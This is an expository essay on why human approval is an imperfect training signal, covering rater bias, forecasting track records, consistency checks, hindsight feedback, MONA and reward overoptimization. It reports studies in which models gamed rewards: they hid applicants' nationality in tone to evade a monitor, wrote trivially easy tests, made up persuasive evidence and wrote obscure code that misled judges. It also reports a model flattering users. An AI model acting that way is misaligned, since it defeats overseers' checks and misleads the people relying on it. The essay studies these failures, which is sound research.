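Real raters are influenced by how confident an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out cases where the model refused to answer, they found these error rates:

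| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers wrongly judged the cautious outputs to be more error-prone than the assertive ones. They marked errors in the cautious outputs about three times as often, while the researchers found errors in them about half as often. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also come across as more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show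 that tone caused the higher quality ratings.

These raters could have checked the facts, and their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But looking facts up takes effort, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs they checked for errors. Raters who don't make the effort can give the same approvals as raters who lack the skill. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI-suggested labels, found that reviewers had a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

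*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts sometimes judge the quality of citations by lazy rules of thumb. People who collect preference data often don't tell experts what to look for, because they assume the reward model will learn the experts' criteria from their choices. But if an expert prefers an answer for its long list of references without opening them, the reward model will learn that preference too. The paper suggests giving raters explicit criteria for citations, or tools that show them the relevant passages in the cited works.

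Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then measured how well each feature predicted which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

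They then tested 266 misconceptions, such as popular myths about diet. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the misconception with an explanation and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human comparisons, scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each false response was the one, out of 4,096 attempts, that another reward model scored highest.

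Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. They used an AI grader on 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, after it had matched the researchers' majority label in 92% of 299 test cases. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

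| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers in the role of users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, so the earlier result is weaker evidence that raters reward flattery than it first seemed. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate agreement could cause trouble, because if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreeing is good in general and so favour agreeing with users who are wrong.

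### Do the errors average out?

Individual raters don't need to be reliable if there are enough of them and their errors are independent. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the correct answer to a wrong one. A majority of five raters will choose correctly 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The 2017 paper allowed for this kind of noise by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Random choices make the preference look weaker, but they don't change which answer comes out ahead.

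If the wrong answer sounds more confident and each rater has only a 40% chance of preferring the correct one, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of five chooses correctly 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Extra ratings measure the raters' shared bias more precisely without reducing it. A reward model trained on all the individual votes produces the same ranking as the majority.

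Pooling can also throw away good judgements. Hosking and colleagues used the most common of several raters' marks for each output, so if one rater in four looks up a claim and finds it false, the other three outvote them.

Raters' biases can partly cancel if they differ. The near-zero preference for agreement in Community Alignment fits this, but the three datasets also differ in the claims they contain and the tasks raters were given, so the variety of raters may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues suggest improving reward models by combining more people's preferences or by assisting labelers. More raters wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, because they would all have watched the same video.

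## What can be judged before the outcome is known?

An answer that people can neither verify nor rank when they receive it may still prove clearly right or wrong later. For example, people can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather once the day is over. How much this helps depends on whether and when the outcome becomes known.

People can check a forecast of next month's oil price soon enough to decide how far to trust the same forecaster next time. A city that has to choose the height of its sea wall now can't wait to check a forecast of the sea level in 2100. Some advice can never be checked this way, because its merit depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. If a central bank raises interest rates on an AI system's advice and a recession follows, nobody can see what would have happened at the old rate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri,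 Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a court that jails a suspect because a model predicts that they would commit another crime. Once the suspect is in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have.

When people make the same kind of decision many times, they can try different options and see which works better. Doctors can give a drug to a random half of their patients and compare the two halves, which shows how well the drug works on average. A central bank can't run the same test on interest rates, because it can't set two at once. Warnings are also hard to judge, because if people heed one and nothing bad happens, they may not know whether they prevented a disaster or responded to a false alarm. And waiting to see whether an AI system causes a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to test a claim that it won't (a later section covers such claims).

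### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

People who can't judge a piece of advice in time may still be able to judge whoever gave it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses how to do this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and doesn't know enough to settle the question. The novice can draw on five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
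- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to appraise experts think of them, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Most of these signs are weaker than they look. A novice may not be able to tell whether an argument's premises are true, and an expert who answers objections smoothly may only be good at debating. Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they are all repeating the same teacher. Agreement among ten copies of one AI model is an extreme case of this problem, which also affects raters who share a bias.

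Goldman gives track records particular weight because a novice can often check them without expertise. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. An astronomer who keeps getting this right probably has expertise, even if the novice can't follow the calculation. The method works only when the novice can recognise the outcome, so it works better for predictions about eclipses than for predictions about interest rates.

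### Scoring a track record

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a forecast of 70% isn't simply right or wrong. The standard measure is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

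Suppose two forecasters answer the same four questions. Both favour the right outcome on three and the wrong one on the fourth, but one is always 80% sure and the other is always certain. The 80% forecaster scores 0.04 three times and 0.64 once, an average of 0.19. The certain forecaster scores 0 three times and 1 once, an average of 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% every time.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the real chance of an event is q, a forecast of p will on average score

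(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate. The q(1 − q) term is the same for every forecaster and depends only on how uncertain the event is. Someone who forecasts only sunrises will therefore score almost perfectly, so forecasters can be compared fairly only when they answer the same questions.

### How many cases are enough?

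It takes a surprisingly long record to detect a useful difference in skill. Suppose a company's current adviser is right 70% of the time, and the company wants to know whether an AI system that is really right 80% of the time is better. It wants at most a 5% chance of preferring a system that is no better than the adviser, and an 80% chance of recognising one that is right 80% of the time. The number of resolved cases it needs is roughly

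n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% in the company's requirements. The company could require at least 93 correct answers out of 120. A system with a 70% success rate would reach that score less than 5% of the time, and one with an 80% rate would reach it about four times in five. At one major decision a month, collecting 120 cases would take ten years. If the company also had to estimate its current adviser's success rate from a separate set of cases, it would need about 230 cases for the adviser and another 230 for the system.

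Assessing rare failures requires even longer records. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. That level of assurance may be enough for a shopping assistant, but not for software that controls a million cars.

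These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the next case is like the earlier ones. If one mistaken belief causes 30 wrong forecasts, those forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. And 3,000 safe landings in good weather are weak evidence about landing in a storm.

One advantage of AI systems is that people can test them in a day on thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known. But a model may have seen those outcomes during training. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) points out that this is hard to rule out without clear information about the training data. Waiting for new questions to resolve avoids the problem, but developers may have replaced the model by then.

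### How good are AI forecasters now?

AI systems have recently built impressive forecasting records on questions that resolve within months. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with people with exceptional forecasting records. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as combining questions from prediction markets with questions generated automatically from databases of, for example, economic statistics.

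On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether governments would restrict data centres. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

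This doesn't yet prove that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters. The cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the strongest in the world. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, which Goldman would tell a novice to consider, but others can check its description of the comparison. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a writer with the opposite interest, since he works with an AI forecasting company. He thinks AI forecasters are now close to skilled people, but he likens tournament wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

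A high score on ForecastBench's market questions may not show forecasting skill. Forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast, and a system could get near the top by repeating it. Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August. None did significantly better than the price after a correction for the number of comparisons, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest to beating it.

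Even so, users now have reasonable grounds to take a good AI forecaster about as seriously as a skilled human one on ordinary questions that will resolve in the next few months. There is much less evidence that AI does as well on the forecasts people need when deciding what to do.

### Forecasts with no record behind them

A policymaker wants to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

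A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose the economy usually does badly after the opposition wins an election. Voters may be turning to the opposition because the economy is already failing, in which case electing it did no harm. A market can pay out on whether the economy shrank after the opposition won, but nobody can observe how the economy would have done if the same voters had chosen differently.

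The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what would have happened, which is impossible with real history. The results can show how much worse an AI system is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the gap may be different in the real world.

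There is almost no track record for judging long-range forecasts. The cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest horizons. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Those scores give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the rest of the century. Even if one group had scored better, its accuracy over three years might not extend to the next eighty.

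A good general forecasting record can fail to carry over to a new subject, as forecasts of AI progress show. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of progress every year. One explanation is that they start from how often similar things have happened before, which normally works well but does badly when a field is changing fast. Some experts argue that this is less of a problem because AI abilities tend to advance together, so many misses may amount to one large miss.

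### Finding errors without knowing the answer

People can sometimes show that a forecaster is wrong before any outcome arrives. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, because no team can win without getting through the group. Fluri and colleagues developed this idea into a general test. They look for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers, and then check whether the model's answers satisfy Q:

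P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to question x. A person needs to be able to check P and Q, but doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, for contradictions in its ratings. Few people could correct its assessment of a difficult position, but even a beginner can see that rotating the board doesn't change who should win when there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one case, reorienting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Deliberate searches found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling.

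Language models did much worse. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a harder test based on Bayes' rule, 59% of its answers strongly violated the rule. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal record. A reviewer can see that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing whether the suspects would have reoffended.

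Paleka and colleagues asked whether consistency could also predict accuracy. They built ten consistency checks and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a bettor could sell it a bet on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

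The forecasters were language models with various prompts, and all the questions had resolved, so the researchers could compare violations with Brier scores. The best check used the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Checking an event against its opposite was less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The analysis covered few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the link.

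On this basis, Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so people can compare forecasters years before the answers exist. But consistency may stop indicating accuracy once developers use the checks as a target. When the researchers automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the model became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not reliably more accurate. Always answering 50% passes several of the ten types of check, and a forecaster who was certain of one detailed but completely false story about the future would pass them all.

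### Feedback after the outcome

A developer can also change when people give their approval. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer's value depends on what happens next, they are rating their own forecast, which the answer may have influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

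The main test used a shopping chatbot, with a larger language model playing the customer and simulating the outcomes. The customer might, for example, want a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask. With ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates it only after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product meets the requirement.

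Two hundred people then shopped with chatbots trained in one of these two ways. The researchers defined true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
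| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally happy with both chatbots at the end of the conversation. But customers who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Their immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility, so the ratings could not be used to tell good advice from bad.

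Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they are inaccurate, because the chatbot's words can't change them and so it has nothing to gain from raising false hopes. This seems right about the incentive, but a chatbot trained on wrong outcomes would still learn to give wrong advice. In the shop, a table of product features settled whether a television had 8K resolution. The researchers acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences will need more sophisticated simulations.

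### Approval before the outcome

There is also a case for ignoring outcomes and rewarding an AI system only for actions that people approve of in advance. Paul Christiano described such systems in *Approval directed agents* in 2014. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he says they choose the action that the human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection", and he contrasts them with systems that pursue a goal. An overseer who judges outcomes directly might have to evaluate the whole future that an action leads to, while an approval-directed system needs only a judgement of the next action. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains that such a system would not lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. The same post warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

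*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a trick now that brings reward later. MONA trains each step only on that step's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look promising to the overseer.

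One experiment used simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then used the tone to decide, which the monitor did not detect. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

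In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In both experiments, MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it.

MONA's drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that people don't understand. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense to them would have rejected it. In the approval formula, MONA lowers the false approval rate for long plans (f) but also gives up some correct ones (t). That would be a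 bad tradeoff in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because those systems can do only limited harm.

Farquhar and colleagues also criticise hindsight feedback, with Liang and colleagues in mind. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application. The model went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences.

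This result is a good reason not to use hindsight when a system can influence the outcome that people will see, as the robot hand did by blocking the camera. The objection is weaker in the shop example, because the chatbot can't change a television's resolution. MONA wouldn't help there anyway, because a false claim about a television wins approval in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would leave such cases to scalable oversight.

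The central bank could judge a policy in hindsight only by testing it in a simulated economy, and it would first need a reason to trust the simulation. If it instead approved policies in advance, it could use only those whose benefits its own economists can foresee, and the economists may be wrong about those benefits.

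## What happens when an AI is trained to win approval?

If the central bank trained an AI adviser on its economists' approvals, the adviser would get better at proposing policies that those economists like. Some of its new proposals would be better policies, but others might be bad policies whose flaws the economists tend to miss. The economists' false approval rate (f) could then rise even if they checked every proposal as carefully as before, because f depends on both the judge's skill and which wrong answers the judge sees.

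The argument that training on approval will have this effect has three premises:

1. Training leads a system to produce more of whatever judges approve.
2. On some tasks, a system can make its wrong answers convincing more easily than it can make its answers right.
3. On those tasks, judges don't notice that the convincing answers are wrong.

If all three are true, approval rises faster than correctness.

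RLHF is designed to do what the first premise describes, but whether the other two hold depends on the task. When answers are easy to check, judges notice the wrong ones. If a system is asked to factor a number, for example, the judge will multiply the factors to check them, so a wrong answer won't win approval however confident it sounds. On tasks like this, training a system to win approval also trains it to be correct.

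### How approval can rise while its value falls

Take the fairly good judge from the earlier example and the harder task, on which the system is right one time in ten. Suppose that training on the judge's approvals makes the system slightly more accurate and much more convincing, while the judge's skill stays the same:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 10% | 12% |
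| Correct answers that the judge approves | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 20% | 60% |
| All answers that the judge approves | 27% | 64% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 33% | 17% |

For every 1,000 answers, the judge now approves 18 more correct ones and 348 more wrong ones than before. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.5, down from 4.5. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see it more than double and might conclude that the system had greatly improved.

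If f had stayed at 20%, the gain in accuracy would have raised approval only from 27% to about 28%. A sudden jump in approval on a task the system used to fail is therefore a reason to check its answers against ground truth.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

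In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

The researchers trained reading models with two rewards. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task. The other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. There wasn't enough human data on programming to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.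 This reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

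| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgements that were wrong | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, while approval rose by 9.4 points. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

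The false approval rate can rise even when a system improves. Suppose a system gives 900 wrong answers out of 1,000, and the judge approves 180 of them. If training corrects 600 of the 720 wrong answers that the judge rejected, 300 wrong answers remain and the judge still approves 180. The false approval rate has tripled from 20% to 60%, but only because the system makes fewer obvious mistakes, and most of the answers that the judge approves are now right. Wen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and found that the trained model's wrong answers to those questions were more convincing.

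The judges' comments help to explain why. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence included statistics that judges found authoritative.

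The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Judges had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was clear enough that a judge could easily find the mistake.

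Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models' answers became more correct, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well and often left judges unsure. A developer choosing between the two training methods by approval would therefore have picked the imperfect rewards, which made the model more misleading.

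The models improved at the tasks when they were rewarded for correctness. This also answers the possible objection that they were too weak to improve because they had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The experiment covered only two tasks, and its figures are based on the judges' overall verdicts of correct or incorrect. People giving more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead, a question the researchers leave for future work. The reward for the programming task imitated human judgement instead of coming directly from people. The results are good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, but they can't show how large the effect is in today's much more capable systems.

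### When an imperfect score is still worth using

Every reward model makes mistakes, yet RLHF has clearly improved AI systems in some respects. Whether training on an imperfect score helps depends on the kind of mistakes in the score and how strongly the training optimizes for it.

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer is

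average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above the mean is, on average, one point above the mean in quality. The highest-scoring answer is therefore worse on average than its score implies, but still better than one chosen at random. Choosing from more answers continues to improve the result.

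The benefit of optimising for approval can later reverse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of human labelers and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score at first rose along with the smaller models' scores but later fell, which they call *overoptimization*.

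One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The true score then followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the improvement has disappeared, and further selection makes the answers worse than ones picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods without a separate reward model follow a similar curve.

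Random errors like those in the first formula can't explain the fall, since they only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops being useful.

Rare but very large scoring errors can also make selection useless. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns it 100 undeserved points, while all other scores are accurate to within a point. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of five answers, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of them contains the phrase. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 10,000, the winner will almost certainly contain it and be no better than average.

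Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a general version of this problem. Errors are *light-tailed* if huge ones are vanishingly rare, and *heavy-tailed* if huge ones are rare but common enough to matter. Adult height, for example, is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, but wealth is heavy-tailed. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour can make the highest-scoring model arbitrarily useful. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming any more useful than it was before training, even with the penalty in place. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

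Developers can also collect more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far training may move the model (the same quantity as d² above). Once data is the limit, a developer who wanted to double the improvement would have to raise M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks overoptimization. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and adding random noise to the choices didn't change its form.

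In both sets of experiments, however, the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where labelers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and they give the robot hand as an example. More comparisons can help a reward model predict its labelers' choices better, and fresh comparisons during training can expose answers that only the reward model overrates, but neither helps with errors that the labelers miss.

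### Evidence from more capable systems

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). This fits with the finding that raters often prefer agreeable answers, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such preferences make a model drift towards agreement. The withdrawal shows that a developer can release a model with this fault and notice it afterwards, though it doesn't by itself show what in the training caused the flattery. Convincing factual errors would probably take longer to notice than excessive flattery, which is fairly easy to spot.

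In a large study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn of a conversation, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. For two open models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For commercial models, the gain in persuasiveness was about 0.6 points.

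That reward didn't favour false claims. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations were packed with claims, true or false, so the loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. Raters who don't prefer falsehoods can therefore still push a system towards error if they reward something it can produce more of at the expense of accuracy.

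Current AI systems are already very good at convincing people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a text conversation with an AI moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, moved it by 8.3 points. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

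The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than coached debaters. People also had little sense of which claims were true. Their impression that their partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

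These results support the premise that a system can be convincing without being right. They don't give a false approval rate, since a policy proposal has no answer key and nobody asked the participants to check anything. Among people who answered the policy questions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, but less so about approval, because raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it.

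### Misleading people without trying to

None of this requires an AI system to want to deceive anyone. In RLHF, judges mark down the errors they notice, so training makes those errors rarer and leaves the others. Moths came to look like bark in a similar way, because birds ate the ones they could see and the ones they missed survived to breed. Bowkis and colleagues accordingly assume, in their argument about AI-run safety research, that the AI systems are not secretly working against their developers.

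A developer who looks only for deliberate deception may therefore miss the problem. Earlier researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a particular trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own programming model, where it did little better than guessing. They tested only one detector on one small model, so other methods might work. But good results on a model built to misbehave are weak evidence that a detector will catch errors that emerged from ordinary training.

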